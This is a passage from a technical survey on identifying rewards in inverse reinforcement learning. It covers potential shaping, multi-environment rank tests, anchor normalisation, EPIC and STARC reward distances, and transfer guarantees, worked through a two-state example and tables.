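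Potential shaping explains why this works. At a discount factor of 0.5, a potential can turn "1 per step in B" into "0.5 for choosing B", but at 0.9 the same potential turns it into "0.9 for choosing B". Each environment has its own family of shaped rewards, and only a reward that belongs to both families can explain both policies. Skalse and Abate describe shaping as moving reward forwards or backwards in time, with compensation that is correct for only one discount factor. For example, an extra 5 now and a loss of 10 one step later cancel at a discount factor of 0.5 but leave a net loss of 4 at 0.9.

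In the two-state example, the agent chooses B with a probability that depends on c + γb. The true reward has b = 1 and c = 0, so with a discount factor of 0.9 this probability is e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 1), or 0.711. The table shows the probability under four rewards that are indistinguishable in the original environment.

| Reward | Original environment, discount 0.5 | Discount 0.9 | Actions swapped, discount 0.5 |
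|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step in B | 0.622 | 0.711 | 0.378 |
| 0.5 for each choice of B | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| −1 per step in B, 1 for each choice of B | 0.622 | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| 0.5 for each arrival in B | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.378 |

An observer who sees probabilities of 0.622 at a discount of 0.5 and 0.711 at a discount of 0.9 can solve c + 0.5b = 0.5 and c + 0.9b = 0.9. The only solution is b = 1 and c = 0, so the agent wants to be in B and has no preference between the actions themselves.

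The theorem covers only rewards that depend on the state and action, so it does not apply to the arrival reward, which depends on the next state. The arrival reward differs from the true one only by potential shaping at a discount factor of 0.5. As long as the discount factor stays the same, the ambiguity is harmless and no change of dynamics will reveal the difference, but changing the discount factor will.

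Cao and colleagues also tried the method on a random MDP with 10 states and 5 actions. A reward fitted only to the policy of an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 reproduced that policy almost perfectly but was far from the true reward. When they also used the policy of an agent with a discount factor of 0.25, the fitted reward matched the true one up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large.

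### A test to run before collecting data

The definition of value-distinguishing environments is awkward to check directly. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replaced it with an equivalent test on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of linearly independent columns. The matrix has a block for each action a, with I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side, and these blocks are stacked vertically. Here P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities in the two environments, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix, which has 2n columns, has rank 2n − 1. The test uses only the transition probabilities and discount factors, so an observer can run it before watching any behaviour.

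For the two-state example at discounts 0.5 and 0.9, the matrix has four columns and a rank of three, so the example passes the test. When only the discount factor differs, a simpler test is enough. The environments fail it if some assignment of unequal values to the states makes all actions in each state lead to the same expected value, because the agent's choices would then carry no information about those values.

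Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them passed. On a grid of 100 squares, changing how often the agent slipped in a random direction was enough, and so was changing only the discount factor.

Environments that pass the rank test may still be too similar to be useful. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are close to redundant, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the estimated reward. Suppose the two-state agent's second discount factor is 0.51 instead of 0.9. Under the true reward, it chooses B with probability 0.625, compared with 0.622 under the action reward. Separating these probabilities by two standard errors takes about 170,000 observed choices, compared with about 120 when the discount factor is 0.9. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also make the rank test misleading,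 so Rolland and colleagues provide a stricter version that allows a margin for them.

### Preferences that no environment reveals

Some rewards cannot be identified however many environments the observer adds. Rolland and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the state includes an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. For example, a commuter's choices can show how much worse cycling is than driving in the rain. But they cannot show how much the commuter dislikes rain itself, even if the observer also watches the commuter in a wetter city, because the choices do not affect how often it rains.

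Failing to identify the reward may not matter if the aim is to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues show that data from two environments predict the agent's policy in a third if and only if watching the agent in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent in a random direction. The reward was never identifiable, but any reward that fitted the policies from four environments with different wind patterns also gave the optimal policy under other wind patterns.

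They found the same in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The matrix had rank 552, but identification required 799. Data from two levels of volatility were still enough to predict the firm's investment at a third, much higher level. Such predictions are safe only while the variable remains outside the agent's control. If the commuter could move to a drier city, the missing preference about rain would matter.

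### Choosing informative environments

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so several researchers have studied how to choose environments so that fewer are needed. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability distribution over rewards and use regret to choose the next environment. For each environment, they find the policy with the lowest expected regret under the current distribution. They then ask for a demonstration in the environment where this lowest regret is largest. This avoids collecting demonstrations to resolve uncertainty that would not affect any decision. It also avoids impossible environments, where regret is low because every policy does about equally badly.

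In one test, an expert walked to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. Repeated demonstrations in the same maze revealed only the nearest goal. The method located all three goals and most of the lava from two demonstrations in each of three mazes chosen by the regret rule. Three random mazes did not reveal all the goals, and some random mazes had no route to any goal.

The advantage was less consistent in larger problems. Kleine Buening and colleagues gave each method 50 demonstrations from which to learn a reward or a policy, then tested the result in environments where they had not observed the expert. The table gives average scores, with 0 for random behaviour and 100 for the expert. The last three tasks use simulated robots.

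| Task | Reward from chosen environments | Reward from random environments | Reward from one environment | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Learning from several environments beat learning from one in every task, though the gain in the maze was very small when the environments were random. Choosing the environments carefully helped in the maze and Swimmer, but not in Hopper or HalfCheetah, where the differences were within the margin of error. In Swimmer, copying the expert's actions did better than any learned reward, because those actions still worked well when the physics changed.

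Two papers from 2026 continue this work by studying how to choose the environments. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, a teacher picks the environments that add the most new constraints on the reward. When teaching with demonstrations, this teacher used 4.9 environments on average, compared with 6.2 when the same budget was spread evenly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the two-environment theorems do not say which dynamics to choose when demonstrations are scarce, and that an earlier method for designing dynamics worked in experiments but had no theoretical guarantees. Its setting suits cases where rearranging the environment is much easier than collecting a demonstration, as may be true when a person teaches a robot to handle objects on a table.

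### Can one person supply the variety?

Changing the dynamics is often practical. A psychologist can rebuild a mouse's maze, and a driver can take the same car over different terrain. Rolland and colleagues add that no experiment is needed if the surroundings change on their own, as financial markets constantly do, provided the agent adapts and its reward stays the same. Both conditions can fail for people. A commuter may keep to an old route for weeks after a faster road opens, and an observer who assumes the commuter has adapted would infer that they prefer the old route. Over a longer period the commuter has time to adapt, but their reward may also change if they have a child, change jobs or come to enjoy cycling.

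Changing the discount factor is harder, because nobody can set another person's patience. An observer can instead look for people who share a reward but differ in patience. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of intensive-care teams that take patients off ventilators at different speeds, and interprets a more aggressive approach as a shorter planning horizon. But the teams could also differ because some doctors worry more about taking a patient off too early, in which case they would not share a reward.

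The observer must also know the discount factors, which Yao and colleagues consider unrealistic in most applications. They show that with wrong discount factors, either no reward fits or only one does, and it may not be the true one. In the two-state example, suppose the observer believes the second discount factor is 0.7 when it is really 0.9. The equations are then c + 0.5b = 0.5 and c + 0.7b = 0.9, so b = 2 and c = −0.5. The observer would conclude that the agent dislikes choosing B, and nothing in the data would contradict this. In experiments with more than two agents, Yao and colleagues found that only a small range of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so additional agents can help reveal a wrong guess.

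The agent's temperature matters in the same way. People may well choose less consistently in unfamiliar surroundings. Suppose the two-state agent has the true reward, but its temperature rises from 1 to 1.8 when the discount factor changes. It would then choose B with probability 0.622 again, just as it would if it cared only about the action. An observer who knew the new temperature could correct for it, but if the observer doesn't know how the agent departs from rationality, watching it in more environments may not remove the ambiguity.

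## Which assumptions about the reward settle it from one environment?

An observer who cannot change the agent's environment may still know something about the agent's reward. For example, a courier firm may know that its drivers care about where they end up, not about which way they turn the wheel, and a bus operator may know from its accounts what a new engine costs. The behaviour of a soft-optimal agent leaves one number per state undetermined, the value v(s), so outside knowledge identifies the reward if it determines these values exactly or up to a shared constant. Preferring sparse or low-rank rewards is different because it requires no knowledge of the task.

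### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose the observer knows that the agent cares only about which state it is in. The formula of Cao and colleagues must then give the same reward for every action in a state. Subtracting the formula for a reference action a₀ from the formula for any other action a removes the reward and leaves

α[log π(a | s) − log π(a₀ | s)] = γ(E[v(s′) | s, a] − E[v(s′) | s, a₀])

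The observer knows everything in the equation except v. In the two-state example, the left side for choosing B over A is log(0.622/0.378) = 0.5, and the right side is 0.5(v(B) − v(A)), so v(B) exceeds v(A) by 1. Since the same moves are available from both states, the reward per step must be exactly 1 higher in B than in A. The observer therefore knows the reward except for a constant added to both states.

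The agent's behaviour can also show that the assumption is false. If the agent chose B with probability 0.622 from A but 0.731 from B, then v(B) − v(A) would have to be both 1 and 2, so no state-only reward would fit. In such cases, Cao and colleagues suggest using the v that comes closest to solving the equations, which makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action. But a state-only reward can fit even when the assumption is false. If the agent liked choosing B but didn't care about being there, an observer who assumed a state-only reward would still conclude that it wants to be in B.

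### When actions make no difference

If a coin toss decides the next state in this example, whichever action the agent takes, the right side of the equation is zero for every v. A soft-optimal agent with a state-only reward then chooses each action half the time, whether a step in B earns 1, 1,000 or −1,000, so nobody can learn anything about its reward from its behaviour.

Cao and colleagues proved that a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if, whenever the states are assigned values that are not all equal, some state has two actions with different expected next values. The same condition determines whether changing only the discount factor can identify a reward that also depends on actions.

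When transitions are deterministic, a graph shows whether the condition holds. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. In the original example, the agent can reach both A and B from A, so one link is enough to connect the states.

An environment where a security guard chooses a post for each shift, and day and night shifts alternate, fails this test. Links connect the day states only with one another, and the night states only with one another. With a discount factor of 0.5, adding 1 to the reward for every day shift and subtracting 2 for every night shift leaves the guard's behaviour unchanged. The guard's choices can therefore show which post the guard prefers, but not whether the guard dislikes nights.

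When transitions are random, linked states are not enough to identify the reward. Suppose there are three states, low, middle and high. From each state, one action always leads to middle, and the other leads to low or high with equal probability. All three states are linked, but an agent that earns 10 in high and −10 in low makes the same choices as an agent that earns nothing anywhere, because both actions have the same expected value. Cao and colleagues show that the graph test works again if each state offers as many independent actions as there are possible next states. This example doesn't meet that condition because each state has two actions and three possible next states.

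### Learning a state-only reward with a classifier

Fu, Luo and Levine built the state-only assumption into adversarial IRL, the method behind the simulated ant that learned to crawl after losing the use of two legs. Like GAIL, the method trains a policy against a classifier, but as Kang explains, the classifier here gives each transition a score of the form

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is meant to represent the reward and h, a potential, to account for the effects of shaping. The classifier estimates the probability that a transition came from the expert as exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s)), where π is the current policy. The policy then learns to produce transitions that the classifier attributes to the expert.

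If training succeeds completely, the classifier can only guess, so its estimate is 1/2 for every transition and f equals the logarithm of the probability that the expert chooses the action. The observer could have learned this by copying the expert's policy, so everything the method adds comes from splitting f into g and h.

Kang proves that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, chains of links connect all the states, and training reaches its exact equilibrium. If g may also depend on the action, h can be any function and g will adjust to match it. Random transitions are also a problem because f varies with the next state, while the expert's choice probability does not. A later variant replaces h(s′) with its expected value, which repairs the fit but would still not identify the reward in the example with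 low, middle and high states.

The original paper stated a similar condition on links between states. Cao and colleagues found that this condition was imprecise about the role of the actions and, on some readings, too weak for the result to hold.

### Rewards that stay constant until a deadline

An agent whose task ends after a fixed number of steps behaves differently near the end, because it has less future to plan for. If its reward does not change over time, this change in behaviour helps separate immediate reward from future value. Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 how the change in behaviour can identify a reward when transitions are deterministic, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions. The reward may depend on the action as well as the state.

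Two decisions are enough to distinguish a reward for being in B from a reward for choosing B, if the two-state agent starts in A and nothing after the second decision matters to it. Let b again be the reward for each step in B and c the reward for each choice of B. At the second decision the next state is irrelevant, so the log-odds of choosing B are c. At the first decision they are c + 0.5b. An agent rewarded only for being in B chooses B with probability 0.622 at the first decision and 0.5 at the second, while an agent rewarded only for choosing B does so with probability 0.622 both times.

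For deterministic transitions, it is enough that the agent can reach every state from the starting state and return to the start by loops whose lengths have no common factor. If the agent can stay put in the starting state, the horizon need only be one step longer than the distance to the furthest state. Otherwise, with loops of lengths R and R′ and a greatest distance of d, a horizon of d + RR′ steps is enough. Suppose a courier can go from the depot to the shop or the warehouse, from the warehouse only to the shop, and from the shop only to the depot. The courier has loops of two and three steps and a greatest distance of one, so seven steps are enough. The security guard's loops all have even lengths, so no horizon would reveal how the guard feels about nights.

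When transitions are random, each sequence of actions gives a list of the expected time the agent spends in each state, with later steps discounted. In general, if there are n states, the possible sequences must give n linearly independent lists.

The observer must also know what the final state is worth to the agent. If the original agent also gets a reward of 1 for ending in B, it chooses B with probability 0.622 at both decisions. An observer who assumes that the final state is worth nothing will then conclude that the agent likes choosing B. The data are also harder to collect, because the policy now changes from step to step and the observer needs many complete episodes rather than one long recording.

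### Known features

Another approach is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as travel time, tolls and distance, so only the weights are unknown. The formula of Cao and colleagues leads to a simple test of whether behaviour identifies the weights. The test uses two matrices. The matrix F has a column for each feature and a row for each state-action pair. The matrix M stacks the matrices I − γPₐ for all the actions, and its columns span every change to the reward that leaves the policy the same. If the d features are linearly independent and there are n states, the weights are identifiable exactly when F and M, placed side by side, have rank d + n. If the rank is lower, some combination of the features is itself potential shaping.

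In the two-state example, the features "being in B" and "choosing B" fail the test. The rank is three instead of four because a reward of 1 for being in B and −0.5 for choosing B cancel out. Replacing "choosing B" with "staying put" raises the rank to four, so a reward can depend on actions and still be identifiable. An agent that likes staying put chooses B more often from B than from A, and the size of that gap shows how much it likes staying put. How often it chooses B overall then shows how much it likes being there.

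A longer list of features is less likely to omit something the agent cares about, but more likely to contain a combination of features whose weight behaviour cannot reveal. With n states and k actions, a policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so it cannot determine more than that many weights.

### Setting one action's payoff

Economists found the same ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice models. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that two payoff functions lead to the same choice probabilities only if they differ by potential shaping. Economists usually resolve this by choosing one action in each state, called the anchor action, and setting its payoff in advance, often to zero. In Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine.

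Setting the anchor's payoff fixes v. If the anchor action in state s is aₛ and its payoff is g(s), the formula for the reward rearranges to

v(s) = g(s) − α log π(aₛ | s) + γE[v(s′) | s, aₛ]

This equation has the same form as the one for the value of a policy that always takes the anchor action, and it has exactly one solution. The term −α log π(aₛ | s) is large where the agent rarely chooses the anchor, which suggests that a better action is available in that state. Once v is known, the original formula gives the reward for every other action.

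In the two-state example, let action A be the anchor and set its payoff to zero in both states. The agent chooses A with probability 0.378, and −log 0.378 is 0.974, so v = 0.974 + 0.5v, which gives v = 1.948 in both states. The payoff of choosing action B is then −0.474 + 1.948 − 0.974 = 0.5. The method returns a reward for choosing action B, although the true reward is for being in state B. The anchor's payoff should not have been zero in state B, because an agent there earns 1 for that step even if it chooses A.

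Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction". Each policy that gives every action some probability fits exactly one reward with the chosen anchor payoffs, so no such policy could show that the payoffs are wrong. This is useful for someone who wants a model that can fit any such behaviour, but it means that a good fit is no evidence for the normalisation, whereas a state-only assumption can fail to fit the behaviour.

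*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises the anchor by fixing a weighted average of the payoffs in each state. The weight can all go on one action, as with an anchor, or be spread equally across the actions. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the reward in the ambiguity set with the smallest average squared payoff over the states and actions the agent visits. They describe this as selecting a canonical representative, not as removing the ambiguity.

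The table applies five assumptions to the same behaviour.

| Assumption | Reward selected in the two-state example |
|---|---|
| The reward depends only on the state | 1 per step in B, plus any constant |
| Choosing A pays 0 in both states | 0.5 for choosing B |
| Choosing A pays 0 in state A and 1 in state B | 1 per step in B |
| Payoffs in each state average 0 | 0.25 for choosing B, −0.25 for choosing A |
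| Average squared payoff is as small as possible | 0.2 per step in B, plus 0.4 for choosing B, minus 0.37 at every step |

Every reward in the table makes a soft-optimal agent choose B with probability 0.622. The third row gives the true reward, and the first gives it up to a constant, because their assumptions happen to be true of this agent. More observations would make the estimates of the other rewards more precise but no closer to the true reward.

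The choice of normalisation does not matter for comparing policies in the original environment, because potential shaping changes all their returns by the same amount. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that an analyst can therefore skip the normalisation and use log π(a | s) as the reward. In the two-state example, always choosing B from state A returns −0.948, and always choosing A returns −1.948. The difference is 1, as it is under the true reward. The same reward also predicts what the agent would do if an option were removed. It does not generally predict behaviour under new transition probabilities or a new discount factor, where a wrong normalisation can cause errors.

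### What recent estimators recover

The three papers also give guarantees about how accurately an observer can estimate the selected reward from limited data. Belomestny and colleagues first fit the policy and then compute the reward with the smallest average squared payoff. When the transition probabilities are known, the squared error after N observations falls roughly in proportion to

N^(−2β/(2β + d))

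where d is the number of dimensions of the state and β measures how smoothly the Q-values vary with the state. With β = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions and about 11 times as much in ten. The researchers also prove that no estimator can improve on this exponent, even if it knows v in advance. The remaining difficulty is in estimating the policy.

Van der Laan and colleagues provide confidence intervals for quantities such as the return of a new policy. They correct for the first-order bias from plugging machine-learned estimates into a formula. If those estimates are accurate enough, the final estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n recorded trajectories, and its variance reaches the theoretical minimum for large samples. When the quantity depends on a normalised reward, the interval reflects sampling error but not the possibility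 that the normalisation is false.

GenPQR, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, needs only standard classification and regression. A classifier estimates log π, and a series of regressions then estimates the Q-values of a reference policy under the reward log π − g. Subtracting each state's average Q-value under the reference policy from these Q-values and adding g gives the normalised reward. The paper bounds the error in this reward in terms of the classification and regression errors. The bound is looser when the reference policy often takes actions that the agent seldom takes.

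The anchor action, whose payoff is known, may be rare in the data. DeepPQR, an earlier method by Geng and colleagues, learns future values only from the occasions when the agent took the anchor action, whereas GenPQR uses all the transitions. In simulations with 200 trajectories, where the anchor made up 16% of the choices, the mean squared error of the reward was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and an anchor share of 25%, the errors were 0.70 for DeepPQR and 0.60 for GenPQR. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error was above 4 and GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

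One experiment measured the payoff instead of assuming it. Alongside 2,500 trajectories of behaviour without rewards, the researchers used a second dataset that recorded states and noisy rewards but not actions. This gave the average reward in each state, which is enough for the normalisation. With 5,000 trajectories in the second dataset, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with a zero-payoff anchor. Both normalisations were true in the simulation, so the improvement came from the extra data. In medicine, an analyst could use records of patients' outcomes under standard care to set the average payoff, but this would identify a doctor's reward only if the doctor was trying to improve the recorded outcome.

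## When does the remaining ambiguity cause harm?

An observer with neither a second environment nor a safe assumption about the reward is left with many rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Whether this matters depends on how the reward will be used. A bus operator who wants to predict engine replacements for the same fleet can use any of these rewards, because they all lead to the same behaviour. If the operator is considering buses whose engines wear out differently, the same rewards may lead to different predictions for the new fleet.

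### What each use requires

For each use, some differences between the learned reward and the true one do no harm. The table lists these harmless differences and shows whether perfect knowledge of the agent's policy in one environment rules out all the harmful ones. It draws on results by Skalse and Abate and assumes that the behavioural model is correct.

| Use of the reward | Harmless differences | Is a soft-optimal policy enough? | Is an optimal policy enough? |
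|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the same agent in the same environment | Any that leave its policy unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Find the best policy in the same environment | Any that leave the optimal actions unchanged | Yes | Yes, if it takes every optimal action |
| Rank all policies in the same environment | Potential shaping, positive scaling, redistribution | Yes | No |
| Plan under new transition probabilities | Potential shaping, positive scaling | No | No |
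| Plan under a new discount factor as well | Adding a constant, positive scaling | No | No |

In almost every environment, optimal behaviour is not enough to determine how the reward ranks policies. Skalse and Abate prove that, unless the environment has only one state and two actions, some pair of rewards has the same optimal policies but ranks the other policies differently.

### When actions change their effects

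Suppose an observer watches the two-state agent and settles on a reward of 0.5 for each press of the B button. The observer gives this reward to a machine in an environment with the buttons swapped, so that pressing B leads to state A. The machine presses B every time. If it starts in A, it stays there for ever and gets a return of 1 under the learned reward but 0 under the true one. Pressing A every time would give a true return of 1. No policy has a true return below 0, so the machine's policy is optimal under the learned reward but has the lowest possible true return.

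A reward of 0.5 for each arrival in B fits the original behaviour equally well and still works after the swap. The machine presses A, arrives in B and stays there. Both rewards come from shaping the true reward with the same potential, so the first fails because it is tied to the action. It still rewards pressing B when that no longer leads to state B. The second rewards the machine only for reaching state B. Because it depends on the next state, its shaping terms cancel under any transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

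A much smaller change than a swap can cause the same failure. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities differ in even one state, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour include some that are as far apart as possible in the new environment. Their example is a grid that wraps around at the edges. In the original environment the ground is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If moves to the left get the opposite rewards, both reward functions produce the same behaviour on slippery ground. On dry ground, where the agent always moves straight, it goes right under the first and left under the second.

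They prove a similar result for the discount factor, provided that the agent's actions affect which states it reaches. The shaping terms cancel only at the discount factor used to define them. If the discount factor changes even slightly, part of the shaping remains, and with a large enough potential it can outweigh the rest of the reward.

These theorems concern the worst rewards in the ambiguity set. They show that a perfect fit cannot guarantee transfer, but not how often a given algorithm will select a reward that fails to transfer.

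### Means mistaken for ends

In the two-state example, pressing B has only instrumental value, as a way to reach state B. The button reward makes pressing B valuable for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund et al., 2026) gives an example in which even a slight mixture of the two kinds of value leads to a policy that performs badly under the true reward.

A small error in the learned reward can cause a large loss of true return. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for going through a door, which ends its task. Standing at the door is useful only because the robot can then go through it, but the learned reward also gives 0.02 for each step the robot stands there. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting for ever has a learned return of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, which is more than the robot gets for going through. It therefore waits for ever, and its true return is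 0.

Potential shaping would not cause this in the original environment, because it also penalises the robot for waiting. If the door has potential Φ, each step spent there changes the reward by 0.99Φ − Φ, a loss of 0.01Φ. A bonus can cause harm if it has no matching penalty, or if a change stops the two from cancelling.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A learned reward is rarely equivalent to the true one, so it would help to know how far off it is. The numerical difference between the two doesn't work as a measure, because doubling a reward changes the numbers without changing the best policy. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 per step in B are also very close, yet their best policies are opposite.

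Gleave and colleagues proposed a better measure in 2020, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). As Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, explain, it first replaces each reward with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the brackets stand for states and actions drawn at random, without regard to which transitions are possible. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping have the same C. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two rewards' values of C over random transitions and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for exact opposites.

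EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it cannot show whether two rewards are equivalent in a particular environment. STARC metrics (the name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison) do use them. They replace each reward with a representative that is the same for all rewards that differ by shaping and redistribution. One way to compute it is

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s)

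where V is the value function of any fixed policy, such as choosing at random. The metric then divides the representative by its size, to remove scale, and measures the distance between the results.

The next table gives distances from the true reward in the two-state example. The STARC distances use Skalse and Abate's standard version, which takes the representative with the smallest sum of squares and halves the straight-line distance, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

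| Learned reward | EPIC | STARC, original environment | STARC, buttons swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per step in B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for each arrival in B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 for each press of B | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 per step in B, minus 2 for each move from B to A | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart under both EPIC and STARC. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives 0.5, but half the distance between two perpendicular unit vectors is √2/2. EPIC treats the button reward as unrelated to the true reward in every environment, while STARC treats it as equivalent to the true reward before the swap and as its exact opposite afterwards. Anyone who plans to use a learned reward in a new environment should therefore compute the STARC distance with the new transition probabilities.

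STARC distances also limit regret. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward R₁, and suppose that a learned reward R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then the true loss from switching from π₁ to π₂ satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible true returns, and U is a constant that depends on the environment and the metric but not on the two rewards. The loss for the worst pair of policies also has a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant. A small STARC distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other measure with both bounds can differ from STARC only by bounded factors.

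The constant matters in practice. In the two-state example, consider a policy that starts in A, always moves to B and leaves B half the time. Its true return is 0.8. Under the reward that penalises leaving B, its return is 0, the same as staying in A for ever, so a learner using that reward could switch to staying in A. The switch would lose 0.8 of true return out of a possible 1, although the rewards are only 0.41 apart.

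The regret bound for EPIC is weaker because it uses the overall size of the rewards in R₁ instead of the gap between the best and worst returns. The rewards can be very large even if every policy earns almost the same return, for example when the largest rewards are for transitions that cannot happen. EPIC also gives no lower bound on regret, because some reward functions that rank policies identically in every environment are a positive distance apart.

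Skalse and colleagues tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions. They calculated regret using optimal policies only. Its correlation was 0.778 with EPIC and 0.856 with a comparable STARC metric. Changing how the STARC metric measures size and distance raised its correlation to 0.873.

Estimates of the distance between rewards are much less reliable in large environments. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, though the correct distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the alternatives correctly, with 1.26 for a similar reward, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. Such estimates can help to choose between learned rewards, but they can't show that any of those rewards is safe to optimise.

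### Guarantees for new environments

Restricting the candidate rewards can make transfer possible, but a constraint that affects the agent's choices can hide part of its reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study soft-optimal agents that must also obey constraints, such as a limit on time spent in certain places. In one of their examples, an agent with a single state earns 2 for one action and nothing for the other. At temperature 1 it would choose the first action 88% of the time, but a rule limits it to 75%. Under that rule, any reward of 1.10 or more for the first action would lead to the same behaviour. An observer who didn't know about the rule would infer a reward of 1.10 and wrongly predict that the agent would still choose the first action 75% of the time after the rule was lifted.

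For soft-optimal agents, they prove that the learned reward guarantees the right behaviour under all nearby transition probabilities and all constraint levels if and only if the observer has identified the reward up to a constant. If the reward can be any function of states and actions, one environment with more than one state is never enough to identify it up to a constant. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, one environment may be enough. The rank test from the previous section can confirm this once the constraint costs are added as extra columns.

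The experiment used a grid of 36 squares, with limits on how often the agent could visit two areas. One set of candidate rewards covered only the 20 edge squares and passed the rank test, while the other covered all 36 squares and failed it. The learner knew the expert's policy exactly. The table shows how much worse the learner did than the expert per step, counting both reward and entropy, when the maximum reward in any square was 0.5.

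| Learning method | Loss with the original limits | Loss with the limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts for the limits, 20 squares | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| Accounts for the limits, 36 squares | Below 0.001 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the limits, 20 squares | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits, 36 squares | 0.010 | 0.59 |

Two methods ignored the limits. The one with more flexible rewards did ten times better than the other in the original setting but twice as badly in the new one, because its rewards were flexible enough to fit the effects of the limits as if they were preferences. Failing the rank test did little harm here by comparison, since the loss was only 0.0017 when the method accounted for the limits.

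In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the same researchers use principal angles, which measure how much two linear spaces differ in direction, to establish two guarantees. A reward learned from two experts' demonstrations transfers to any transition probabilities if the experts' environments are different enough, and a reward learned from one expert transfers to small changes in the transition probabilities.

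The second guarantee is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that even a tiny change can be disastrous, as the two-state example shows. Let b again be the reward for each step in B and c the reward for each press of B. Every reward with c + 0.5b = 0.5 fits the original behaviour. Now suppose each button has a 0.1% chance of doing the other's job. The advantage of pressing B falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.001b. If b is between 0 and 1, the advantage barely changes. But if b = 1,000 and c = −499.5, which also fits, the advantage becomes −0.5 and the best policy reverses. Small changes are much less dangerous if something limits the size of the candidate rewards.

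A user who doesn't know which environment comes next can prepare for a range of them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* evaluates a learned reward by its worst loss over a set of possible transition probabilities.

### Keeping every reward that fits

Most IRL algorithms return one reward and don't show how different the other rewards that fit the behaviour are. Feasible-set methods return all the rewards that fit. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) traces this work to a 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues, which showed how much data is enough to estimate the set when the agent is optimal and the researcher can sample any transition. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues added a lower bound on the data that any method needs in a similar setting.

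A user who has the whole set of remaining candidates can check whether they disagree about the decision at hand. In the two-state example, they all favour pressing B in the original environment. After the swap, those with b above 0.5 favour pressing A, and those with b below 0.5 favour pressing B. The user therefore needs to find out only whether b is above 0.5, not its exact value.

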